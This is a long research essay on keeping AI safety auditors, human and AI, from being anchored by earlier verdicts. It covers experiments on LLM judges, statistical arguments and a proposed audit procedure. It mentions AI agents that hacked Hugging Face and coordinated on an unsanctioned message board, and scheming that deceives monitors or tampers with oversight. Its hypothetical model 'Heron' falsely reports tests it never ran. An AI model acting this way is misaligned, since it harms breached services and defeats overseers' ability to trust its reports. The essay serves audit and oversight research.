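Kapetanovic and colleagues warned GPT-4.1 that earlier scores "MUST NOT influence your judgment". The warning helped with the compliance labels but not with the summary. Instructing the model to reason step by step made the drop in the summary's score larger, and the small benefit in the compliance cases could be due to chance. On the 222 cases the classifier got wrong, both instructions helped GPT-4.1 correct more errors, but with either one it still corrected more when it hadn't seen the label. With step-by-step reasoning, for example, it corrected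 37% without the label and 23% with it.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to reliably reduce anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that more reasoning did not reduce it at all. Asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering helped slightly on all five test questions, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant.

Promising prompts can also fail on new material. When Liu and Gao relabelled each assurance as a claim "to verify", detection under false assurances rose by 18 points in their first test, but by only 8 points on new functions, a gain that could have been chance. They had chosen the best of four methods on the same functions they used to measure the first gain, which tends to exaggerate the chosen method's benefit.

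#### Checking each claim separately

Liu and Gao then tried splitting the work into two calls. In the first, a model checks each claim against the code, quotes the deciding line and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second, the model audits the code using the confirmed claims and a separate list of the refuted ones. Listing the refuted claims helped more than deleting them without comment.

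They finalized this method in advance and tested it once on 300 new pairs. The DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy with true notes stayed the same. Qwen-Plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could have been chance, and it may have lost some accuracy with true notes. The method doubles the number of calls.

Separate checking is the best-supported of these remedies, but it works only for claims that the available evidence can settle. A model can verify whether line 12 contains a safety check, or whether Heron ran a test it claimed to have run, but it can't look up a judgment like "low risk of deception" in a transcript. Separate checking is therefore better suited to findings, while verdicts are better withheld.

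Liu and Gao also tried a method close to sequential unmasking. The model audited the code without notes, then reconsidered with them. On the functions they used to develop methods, this did little against false assurances, with a gain of about 5 points. But it was the only method that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points. Liu and Gao did not repeat the test on new functions.

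#### A fresh session or another model

An AI auditor may also stick with its own earlier answer. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how often models kept their first answer after new information had changed the correct one. On one type of reasoning problem, GPT-5.1 did so 43% of the time, while GPT-5-mini hardly ever did. Starting a new session should remove this influence, because the model no longer sees its previous answer.

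The evidence that reviewing in a new session helps is weak. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. The model then looked for errors, either in the session where it had written the work or in a new one. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were planted. The average F1 was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance.

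The records behind this comparison are also unreliable. Song excluded one old-session run because 92% of its reported findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so they may not have come from a real review. The remaining records for both kinds of session contain no raw model output. Only the old-session reviewer saw the original request. Many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, but the scoring software compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have hidden a benefit of using a fresh session.

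Asking the model for a second review in the old session did worse, at 21.7%, and here the difference from a fresh session was significant. Starting a fresh session takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it cannot protect a model from a verdict that someone copies into the new prompt.

Using a different model for the second review may help more, since it can also make the two reviewers less likely to miss the same errors. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain might have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

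### Are newer models harder to sway?

Most of the models in these experiments are older than the ones companies now use. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested nothing newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the newest models in the labelling study included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu and Gao tested more recent Chinese models, but in nine of their eleven configurations they turned off the reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. That may have made those models easier to mislead, although the prompt still asked them to reason step by step.

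Some evidence suggests that the problem is shrinking. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models from different generations on a task that Polish lawyers and laypeople had already done. The models read simplified criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's ratings were 1.2 points higher on average when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 0.2 points.

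The researchers also asked for an interim rating after the first half of the evidence. This raised GPT-4o's final rating by 0.7 or 1.3 points, depending on the order of the evidence, and GPT-5.2's by at most 0.3. Recording a first judgment may therefore have less effect on a newer model's later one. Prompting was unreliable here too, since telling the models to be ready to justify their ratings made GPT-5.2 more sensitive to the order of the evidence. Neither model saw anyone else's verdict, so the study is only indirect evidence about shielding.

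*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) comes closer, because its models could see which songs earlier models had recommended. In 13 experiments, more capable models and those that reason before answering were less likely to follow the crowd. But they did not reliably correct an early mistake once others had followed it.

Other results don't fit a pattern of steady improvement in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted strongly to a SAFE or VULNERABLE label, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro barely did. False assurances lowered Kimi K3's detection rate by 19 percentage points but had little effect on its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, though K2.6 flagged so much code that little could change its answers. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models including GPT-5 and several versions of Claude agreed with a financial analyst's investment rating more often when they could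 see it. But commercial models agreed with the rating roughly 85% to 90% of the time even when it was hidden, so agreement alone is weak evidence of copying.

A model's existing knowledge may matter more than its age. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), an irrelevant number had no effect on a typical answer from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B to general-knowledge questions. On questions about an invented quantity, the model more or less repeated the number, which may be sensible, since it had no other information. The models Shahriar tested were also more sensitive to labels when finding a vulnerability took careful reasoning (17 points) than when the vulnerability had an obvious signature (10 points). More capable models should resist a wrong verdict on questions they can answer themselves, but deep audits exist largely for questions that no one has yet answered.

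How a model receives its evidence may matter too. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models, including one from Anthropic's current Claude Fable family, on questions with conflicting sources. When the models searched for evidence themselves, the answers of nine of them shifted by 8 to 66 percentage points depending on whether a misleading or a correct document came first in the results. The direction of any effect on the Fable model was unclear because too many of its answers were missing. When the researchers supplied all the documents in full at the start, they detected an effect in only one of the ten models.

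The documents were not verdicts, and the two tests differed in more than the order of the evidence. But an AI auditor that spends weeks choosing which logs to open and which attacks to try is much more like the searching models than like a judge given 20 finished texts. If it reads "pass" first, the verdict could influence which evidence it sees, and the usual experiments on LLM judges would not detect that effect.

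## What is lost when earlier results are withheld?

Withholding an earlier verdict prevents it from misleading later auditors, but also prevents them from learning from it. The case against shielding starts from the principle that people should use all the evidence they have. In practice, a shielded team may also repeat work, search in the wrong places, learn too late about an urgent danger or misunderstand the system. How much of this happens depends largely on whether the company withholds only its verdict or also the findings and evidence behind it.

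### The principle of total evidence

The statistician I. J. Good gave the principle its best-known defence in 1967. He proved that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Evidence is free in this sense if the decision-maker can look at it without giving up anything they care about, including time. Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had made similar arguments decades earlier.

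Suppose, as before, that one model in ten is dangerous. Heron's board gains 1 point by releasing a safe model, loses 19 by releasing a dangerous one and scores 0 by holding a model back. Releasing Heron without further information has an expected score of 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, so the board should hold it back and score 0. Now suppose the board sees the result of the company's quick check, which passes 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. If the board releases only models that pass, its expected score rises to (0.9 × 0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 0.3 × 19) = 0.24.

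Good's general result is

average of (best expected score after seeing the evidence) ≥ best expected score without it.

The left side can't be smaller, because a board that has seen the evidence can still make whatever choice it would have made without it.

The proof is about one person who sees the evidence, updates on it correctly and then decides, which describes the board better than the auditor. The board can read the company's verdict whether or not the auditor has, so shielding the auditor takes no evidence away from the final decision. Shielding also helps the board avoid counting the same pass twice. A board could cite Good in favour of shielding, since a report that only repeats the pass gives it less evidence than a separate reading of the transcripts.

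This answer is weaker if the board can't combine two reports sensibly and just follows the auditor's recommendation. The auditor is then in effect making the decision, and should see everything before recommending anything. Even so, the auditor could record a separate judgment before seeing the earlier results.

According to Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, defenders of Good's principle usually argue that apparent exceptions involve a hidden drawback to learning. Reading an earlier verdict can have such a drawback, because it may make the auditor's report less useful to others. Good's theorem also assumes precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who would put a risk anywhere between 1% and 10%, although this result depends on a contested approach to decisions made in stages.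 Auditors of catastrophic risk often have imprecise beliefs. But an exception to the theorem doesn't show that an earlier verdict does any harm, which would take experiments to establish.

### Paying for the same work twice

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, looked into the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The transcripts were about as long as 10,000 novels, according to Semafor, so the team had AI models analyse them. In six days on site, the team used $400,000 worth of API credits, which pay for access to a company's models.

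At that rate, 60 days would cost $4 million in credits alone. Suppose a rigorous two-month investigation cost $10 million, including salaries and new experiments. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, for all its projects. That would pay for seven such investigations, or three if a second team repeated each one in full.

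If only the verdict is withheld, the second team can still use the first team's transcripts, software and test environments, which are expensive to produce, so it has to repeat far less than the full evaluation. Suppose all $4 million in credits went on reading transcripts, and the second team reread a random tenth of them before seeing anyone's conclusions. This would add $400,000, or 4% of the $10 million budget. Withholding the transcripts as well could add most of the budget again, because the team would have to recreate the behaviour it wanted to study.

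Checking a random tenth of the transcripts is enough to show whether the first team scored too leniently, but it's a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure appears in only three transcripts, the sample will include at least one of them 27% of the time.

Repeating a reading also wastes money if both readings have the same weakness. METR found that its AI analysts sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents they were investigating and excused their conduct. One analyst failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious, and a second then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The second analyst had seen the first one's account, but nobody knows whether a fresh reading by the same kind of model would have been stricter.

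### Red-teamers with a list of known failures

Shielding hurts red-teamers more than it hurts people who score transcripts, because red-teamers are supposed to find failures that nobody else has found. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had three weeks to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. If such a team spends days rediscovering weaknesses the company already knows about, it has less time to look for new ones.

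Known failures also help auditors decide what to test next. If the outside team knows that Heron claimed to have run tests it hadn't run, it can check whether Heron also invents sources or hides failed attempts. Without that information, the team might spend its first week rediscovering the false test claims and never reach a more serious problem.

This is a strong argument for sharing findings with red-teamers, but not for sharing the verdict, since knowing that Heron "passed" would not help the team find anything. However, sharing the findings makes it much harder to estimate how many failures both teams have missed.

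### Estimating what both teams missed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, tag them and put them back, then make a second catch and count how many have tags. If half of the tagged fish turn up again, the second catch probably contains about half of all the fish.

Auditors can do the same with failures. Suppose one red team finds 20 types of failure in Heron and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found half of the first team's failures. If it was equally good at finding the others, its 15 are half of the total:

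estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 types, so about five remain.

Giving the second team the list invalidates this estimate. The table shows three ways the teams could end up with the same 25 failures.

| What the second team does | Second team's failures | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches without the list | 15 | 10 | 30 |
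| Has the list, skips everything on it and finds 5 new failures | 5 | 0 | None, because the formula divides by zero |
| Has the list, reproduces everything on it and finds 5 new failures | 25 | 20 | 25 |

In the last case, the overlap reflects what the second team read and doesn't measure how well it searches, so the formula is unreliable when it implies that nothing remains to be found.

Even without the list, the estimate depends on several assumptions. Heron must not change between the two searches, so the company can't fix the first team's failures before the second team starts. The teams also have to agree on which failures count as the same type. Matching 8 pairs instead of 10 would raise the estimated total to about 38, and matching 12 would lower it to 25. Even if every assumption holds, the numbers are so small that chance alone leaves a range of roughly 25 to 36, or between zero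 and about eleven remaining failures.

The least realistic assumption is that finding one failure has no bearing on which others a team will find. Some failures are easy for any team to find. Suppose Heron has nine obvious failures, which both teams find, and 66 obscure ones, of which the first team finds 11 and the second finds 6. On average, the teams would have one obscure failure in common by chance. They would then report 20 and 15 failures with 10 in common, as before, but 50 would remain undiscovered instead of five.

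Auditors should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum. It could be too high if the teams specialise in different kinds of attack, because they would find few of the same failures even if few remained undiscovered.

In this example, two-thirds of the failures the second team found were repeats. A company that only wants to fix Heron would probably rather find a few more new failures than get a rough estimate of how many are left. A board deciding whether to release Heron might prefer the estimate, particularly if the overlap is small, because a small overlap suggests that both teams missed a lot. To limit duplicated work, the second team can search without the list for a few days and then receive it.

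### Hazards that cannot wait

According to The Decoder, the Hugging Face incident began on 9 July. Fortune (2026) reported that by 28 July, OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached. If the first stage of an audit had found those breaches, and OpenAI had kept them secret until a six-week second stage ended, the services might not have heard about them until September, a delay that no gain in independence could justify.

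But shielding only limits what the later auditors read. The company can still warn its security staff, regulators and the owners of breached services on the day it discovers a problem. If it takes the model offline, the auditors will probably guess why, and their judgment of that problem will be less independent. That loss is acceptable, and their work on other questions may be unaffected.

Withholding some findings can make the audit itself dangerous. For example, auditors who don't know that a model attacked other computers during testing might give it internet access. The company should reveal such a finding before the audit starts, even if the auditors would have learned more by discovering it independently. Shielded auditors who discover an urgent hazard should also report it at once, before they finish their own assessment.

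Under METR's proposals for investigating such incidents, a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, but narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Starting with the narrower investigations gets warnings out earlier, but their conclusions could influence the full investigation.

### Auditors without enough context

An auditor who knows too little about a system may misread the evidence. METR had deep access when it assessed research acceleration, but it wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Auditors with less context would presumably do worse. The Hugging Face investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but returned twice for more data and experiments because the first dataset was too limited.

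A company could provide almost all the context that investigators ask for without revealing its own verdict. METR wants them to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for similar incidents. It also wants them to interview staff, which is harder to reconcile with shielding because an engineer who explains why a log looks strange will often reveal whether the company considers it serious. Auditors could read the transcripts before the interviews, but they might misunderstand some of them at first.

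Shielding is least practical when auditors are reviewing the earlier argument itself. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report, so withholding its reasoning and conclusion would have left them little to review. Anthropic's feedback on their draft also led them to improve some of their methodology, though they did not change any conclusions. If auditors have made a factual mistake, such feedback is more valuable than protection from a verdict, and they can receive it after forming their own view.

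Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a broader reason to be wary of withholding anything. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard even to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra therefore considers it premature to talk of "verifying" safety and thinks people need to see the evidence behind judgments about risk.

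That is a strong objection to permanent secrecy, including the redactions in METR's assessment, but a much weaker one to keeping a verdict from one team for a few weeks. If methods are this unsettled, two teams that each choose their own methods may also learn more from their disagreements than a team that starts with the other's verdict. The argument does count against withholding methods for long, since researchers can't improve a test they haven't seen.

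### Changing who pays and checks the auditor

Even if shielding works and loses little information, another reform might do more good. The best experimental evidence on one alternative comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Its most polluting factories must submit yearly environmental audits, and they used to choose and pay their own auditors. An audit often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, which suggests that auditors never took some of them.

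Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants in each of two regions, they changed four things:

- The trial assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
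- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some readings, with a 20% chance of a check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The reforms cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

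Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat's auditors were often reporting figures they knew or suspected were wrong, so better incentives could help a great deal. Such incentives would help less with honest AI evaluators who overlook something for lack of time or imagination.

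Shielding auditors from earlier results would have done little in Gujarat, because an auditor who wants to please a client can report a reassuring number without having seen anyone else's. AI evaluators can also depend on the companies they evaluate, even when they take no fee. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), and OpenAI supplied the $400,000 in credits for METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents. Hiding OpenAI's conclusions from the investigators would not have changed who paid for the analysis or who decided what data they could see.

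Shielding also does not widen an auditor's assignment. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compare audit systems on several features, including how they choose targets and scope. They describe how, for years, the US government's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups. When the testers did measure them, they found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. An auditor who repeated the original tests without knowing the results would also have missed this.

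The unannounced checks are the closest of Gujarat's reforms to a second audit, and they could work well with shielding. Scoring transcripts takes more judgment than reading a pollution meter, so a regulator who adopted random checks for AI audits would have more reason than Gujarat's regulator to hide the first score from the checker.

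## What should be withheld, from whom and until when?

A company or regulator that hides the first score from a later auditor also has to decide what else to hide and when to reveal it. The procedure proposed below has not been tested as a whole, but each part has some supporting evidence from crime laboratories, medicine or experiments with AI models.

The company's board, security staff and regulators can read the earlier verdict immediately, and only the auditors have to wait. The auditors eventually read everything, in an order adapted from sequential unmasking, so that they record a judgment before they see anything likely to sway it.

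### Who sorts the material

Someone has to go through the earlier evaluation and decide what the auditors can read first. This information manager will learn the verdict, so they can't be a member of the audit team, and they shouldn't be someone who worked on the earlier evaluation. A colleague from the auditors' organisation could do the job. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) suggests that companies appoint liaisons to coordinate with evaluators. A liaison could deliver the files, but a company employee should not choose which ones the auditors see.

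An information manager would be a one-person version of the "clean team" used in company mergers, which reads confidential files but stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions clean teams as a way to protect AI companies' secrets during an audit. The information manager would use the same arrangement to protect the auditors' judgment.

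The manager could rate each item with the forensic worksheet by Quigley-McBride and colleagues. In Heron's file, the "pass" would rate high on biasing power and low on relevance. The statement that Heron falsely claimed to have run a test is highly relevant and fairly objective. The heading above it, "minor issues", is neither, so the manager would delete the heading and keep the statement.

A manager might hide too much, by mistake or under pressure from the company. The auditors should therefore have a neutral list of everything held back, with entries such as "internal assessment, 12 pages, due in week 6". They should also be able to demand any item early, as long as they log when and why. This would be compatible with Charnock and colleagues' recommendation that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Brundage and colleagues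 would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and the list would keep auditors from mistaking a delay for a refusal.

### Six weeks with Heron

| Time | What the auditors receive | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, Monday | Heron, its documentation, its chains of thought and tools for testing it | What each of them already knows about earlier verdicts |
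| Week 1, Thursday | Nothing new | A plan with their questions, tests, definition of deception and stopping rule |
| Week 1, Friday | A description of the company's test methods | Any tests they add as a result |
| Week 3, Friday | Nothing new | First verdict |
| Week 4, Monday | The company's 200 transcripts, without scores | Their own scores |
| Week 4, Thursday | The company's scores and findings, and interviews with staff | Follow-up tests they intend to run |
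| Week 5, Wednesday | The company's corrections of fact | Which corrections they accept |
| Week 5, Friday | Nothing new | Second verdict |
| Week 6, Monday | The company's verdict and its argument | Final verdict, with reasons for any change |
| Week 6, Friday | The company's response | A report containing all three verdicts |

The auditors write their plan before they read about the company's methods, because they might copy those methods if they read about them first. They see the methods only a day later, because a team that never saw them could spend weeks testing the same kind of short conversation the company had already tested.

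Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own metrics and criteria for success or failure, instead of just validating the company's approach. They recommend pre-registration, in which auditors record their questions, metrics and criteria before they have any results. Auditors could still change the scope if something unexpected turned up, and in Heron's case they would date the change.

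The auditors' first verdict should include a probability, the strength of the new evidence and their confidence. They might write that Heron has a 25% chance of being dangerous, that their test results are three times as likely if Heron is dangerous as if it is safe, and that their confidence is moderate because they ran only 40 long tasks. They have not yet read the transcripts behind the company's "pass", because if both verdicts relied on those transcripts, the board could no longer combine them as separate evidence.

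Suppose the auditors then score the transcripts and find nine false claims, where the company's scoring model had found four. Follow-up tests turn up more, so the auditors raise their risk estimate to 40% in their second verdict. In week 6 they learn why the company passed Heron: a broken tool had shown the model that tests had run when they had not. The auditors check the logs, find that this explains three of the nine claims, and lower their final estimate to 35%. The logs justify this change. If the auditors had instead dropped to 10% because the company's staff know Heron well, the report would show that too. The 35% already takes the company's evidence into account, so the board should not lower it again because of the "pass".

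This timetable suits an audit that has to reach a verdict. Red-teamers whose only job is to find new failures should get the findings after a few days.

### Corrections and disagreements

Auditors make factual mistakes, and the people who built a system are well placed to spot them. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct errors in draft findings, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions at set points in the audit. They also want controls that stop companies from steering the outcome, and a record of each response.

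Separating facts from conclusions is one such control. In week 5, Heron's developer would receive a list of factual statements, such as "in transcript 57, Heron reported a test result but ran no test", but not the auditors' verdict. The developer would send the manager its corrections and supporting evidence, and the manager would remove any comment on how serious the problem is. The developer could dispute the auditors' conclusions only in week 6, after they had read its own argument and recorded a final verdict. If its response changed their minds again, they would add a dated revision.

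The manager should keep the first two verdicts private until the report is ready, so that auditors who change their minds don't have to retract a public statement. The peer reviewers who revised private scores showed no significant tendency to stick to their original scores.

Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes between auditors and companies that the normal review can't resolve. An audit like Heron's should also go to arbitration if the earlier and final verdicts would lead the board to different decisions. For example, if the board releases models with a risk below 5%, an estimate of 35% conflicts with "low risk", but 2% doesn't. The arbiter should come from a third organisation and judge the disputed evidence before reading both arguments with the names removed.

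The company should hold Heron back until the arbiter has decided. Because the arbiter can also be wrong, the board should read the opinion the arbiter rejected. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for companies to encourage evaluators to publicly share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of employees.

### Four ways to handle the verdict

Delayed disclosure, as in the timetable, is one of four main options.

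| Option | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure on the first day | Only the auditors' own care | No extra work |
| Delayed disclosure | An independent first verdict, and a record of later changes | A part-time manager and some repeated discoveries |
| Split team, one half shielded and one informed | An independent verdict from the shielded half | Duplicated preparation, and fewer people in each half |
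| Permanent shielding | Independence throughout | No follow-up of known failures, and no check of the company's argument |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting from several weeks to a few months could cost $300,000 to $600,000. Suppose the Heron audit costs $450,000 and occupies six people for six weeks, or $12,500 per person per week. At that rate, a manager who works on it two days a week adds $30,000. If the auditors also spend a tenth of the first three weeks rediscovering known failures, that adds another $22,500. Delayed disclosure would then increase the audit's cost by about 12%.

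That seems an acceptable drawback when a verdict depends heavily on judgment and a board will rely on it. Delaying disclosure loses little information, because the auditors eventually see everything.

Splitting the team is attractive when known failures need immediate follow-up. The informed half can start on them in the first week while the shielded half works alone. The two halves can't share a chat channel or discuss the case, though, and many audit teams are too small to split. METR had only one person on its three-week exercise at Anthropic, while Apollo Research's team of six at OpenAI could split into two groups of three.

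Permanent shielding is best for people or AI models that only score transcripts, because they never need the verdict. Full disclosure makes sense in an emergency, or when the auditor can settle the question from a log regardless of what they expect to find.

### The silence problem

Suppose the manager promises to tell the auditors immediately if Heron failed the company's quick check, but otherwise to say nothing. If the auditors hear nothing, they know that Heron passed. Shielding would then conceal nothing, and if the pass was wrong, the auditors would get the same false assurance as if they had been told the verdict.

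The leak is much smaller if the manager reports only urgent hazards. In the earlier example, one model in ten is dangerous, and the quick check fails 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose a quarter of the failures in each group involve an urgent hazard. The manager then sends an alert for 17.5% of dangerous models and 2.5% of safe ones, so silence multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 82.5/97.5, or about 0.85.

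| What the manager reports at once | Chance that Heron is dangerous, given silence | Chance that Heron passed, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 84% |
| Urgent hazards only | 8.6% | 87.5% |
| Every fail | 3.6% | 100% |

Auditors who are told nothing can still guess that Heron probably passed, because most models do. Shielding can't prevent that guess, but the exception for urgent hazards adds little to it.

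The auditors would learn far more from an alert. In this example only failed models trigger one, so the auditors would know that Heron had failed, and the risk would rise to 44%. This would happen in 4% of audits.

The manager should disclose a finding early only if the auditors need it to prevent harm, including harm from the audit itself. Three rules would limit what they can infer:

- The company and the auditors agree on what counts as urgent before the audit starts, and the definition does not depend on whether the system passed.
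- Every audit begins with the same strict precautions, such as no internet access, so the precautions reveal nothing about this system.
- An alert describes the hazard and the necessary precaution, without a severity rating or an overall conclusion.

The manager would also log each alert, so readers could treat the auditors' later judgments on that subject as informed by the alert. Occasional fake alerts would make real ones less revealing, but they would waste time and might teach auditors to ignore warnings.

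Shielded auditors who discover an urgent hazard on their own need to know whom to tell. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under their proposal, the most serious concerns would eventually go to a government body if other safeguards fail.

### When the auditors already know

Sometimes the verdict is public before the audit begins. This will become more common if companies adopt what Charnock and colleagues recommend, which is continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Each quarter's auditors would know the previous verdict, and many of them would have helped to write it.

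According to a summary, the worksheet by Quigley-McBride and colleagues works best before information reaches an analyst but is still effective at any later point. That seems optimistic for a verdict the auditor has already read, since writing down an influence doesn't remove it. Readers can still use the record to see which judgments to treat with caution.

A better remedy is to bring in new people for the part of the audit that depends most on judgment. The manager could also remove Heron's name from its transcripts and mix them with other models' transcripts, much as a crime laboratory puts a suspect's fingerprint in a line-up. Scorers who had read about Heron's "pass" would then not know which transcripts were Heron's, unless they recognised its style.

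Embedded evaluators are harder to shield because they hear staff opinions every day. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want candid one-on-one conversations with staff, and Charnock and colleagues list meetings and messaging channels among the ways evaluators could gather information. This access is useful, but an evaluator who has it will soon learn what the staff think of Heron.

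The evaluators inside the company could collect the evidence and leave the first verdict to colleagues outside. When they interview staff, they could ask what a log entry means before asking whether it is worrying. They could also record any opinions they hear as leads to investigate.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Independent confirmation is a good standard for opinions too. If an engineer says Heron is harmless, the auditors should give that no weight until they have found evidence of their own. An attestation would not protect them from bias, because it comes from the company they are auditing.

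### Audits that test a developer's claim

An auditor can't test a claim without knowing what it is. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building embedded evaluations around testing developers' safety claims. The principles concern scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Apollo calls them a minimal starting point.

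The auditor can still read the claim first, and should write down what would refute it before reading the argument. Anyone who reads the argument first may think only of the tests it mentions. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence. The table paraphrases them and adds examples of evidence that would count against each.

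| Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training task in which the model scored higher by deceiving its monitor |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | A repeatable test in which the model tampers with its oversight |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt in the company's logs |
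| Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning | Planted examples that the monitors miss |

Knowing these claims in advance probably does little harm. Apollo Research published them on 1 October, more than six weeks before it announced its OpenAI pilot, and meant them for all frontier developers. Since every developer has to be able to make the same claims, an auditor learns very little from them about how good OpenAI's evidence is. OpenAI's argument for them could be much more persuasive, so the auditor should see that argument later.

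Writing down what would refute a claim also exposes weak wording. "Strong tests" is vague, so the auditor should decide how strong the tests have to be before seeing which ones the company ran. The third claim is easy to refute but almost impossible to confirm. If auditors read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no attempt at subversion, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 3,000 attempts in a million sessions. It would be more honest for the company to state how many sessions it searched and how.

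If the auditor can't say what would refute a claim, the developer should rewrite it before the audit continues. Cotra suspects this would happen often, because companies' current claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra also points out that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Asking what would refute a claim can reveal that it is vague, but not that the company has left out an important one. Cotra would have outside investigators form their own hypotheses and test them creatively, as scientists do.

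Cotra's approach is better for discovering unknown dangers, while Apollo's gives a board a definite answer about a specific claim. One audit can use both. Heron's auditors could spend the first week on their own hypotheses, then read the company's claims and write down what would refute each one. They would still not read the company's argument for them until week 6. When the whole job is reviewing a written argument, there is much less to withhold, but the reviewers can at least spend an hour writing down their own thoughts about the claim before they open the document.

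### What to remove from an AI auditor's context

An AI auditor's context is everything it can read while it works, including its instructions, files and search results. The manager should remove earlier verdicts from this context before the auditor starts, because telling models to ignore a verdict has worked only sometimes.

| Item in Heron's file | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| Earlier scores, attempt numbers, or "PASS" in a file name | Removes it |
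| The heading "minor issues", or the name of a respected evaluator | Removes it |
| Other AI auditors' answers | Holds them until each model has answered separately |
| "Low risk of deception" | Holds it until the model has recorded its verdict |
| "Heron did not run the test in transcript 57" | Has a model check it against the log in a separate call |
| "All other test claims match the logs" | Splits it into one claim per transcript and has a model check each |

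The models in Liu and Gao's experiment often left reassuring claims like the last item unchecked. The checks should follow the same timetable as the rest of the audit, so that inherited claims don't influence the first verdict. After that verdict, the auditor can receive the checker's results. Any claim the checker could not settle should go to the auditor as an open question, without the earlier evaluator's answer.

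Even if the files have been cleaned, a model that can search the company's documents or the web may find the risk report by itself. The manager should block the pages that contain it until the model has recorded its first verdict. The software should also save everything the model reads, so the team can search the record for words such as "pass", "safe" and "approved". If the earlier verdict got through, the team can fix the leak and run that part of the audit again in a new session.

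## How could shielding be tested in AI audits?

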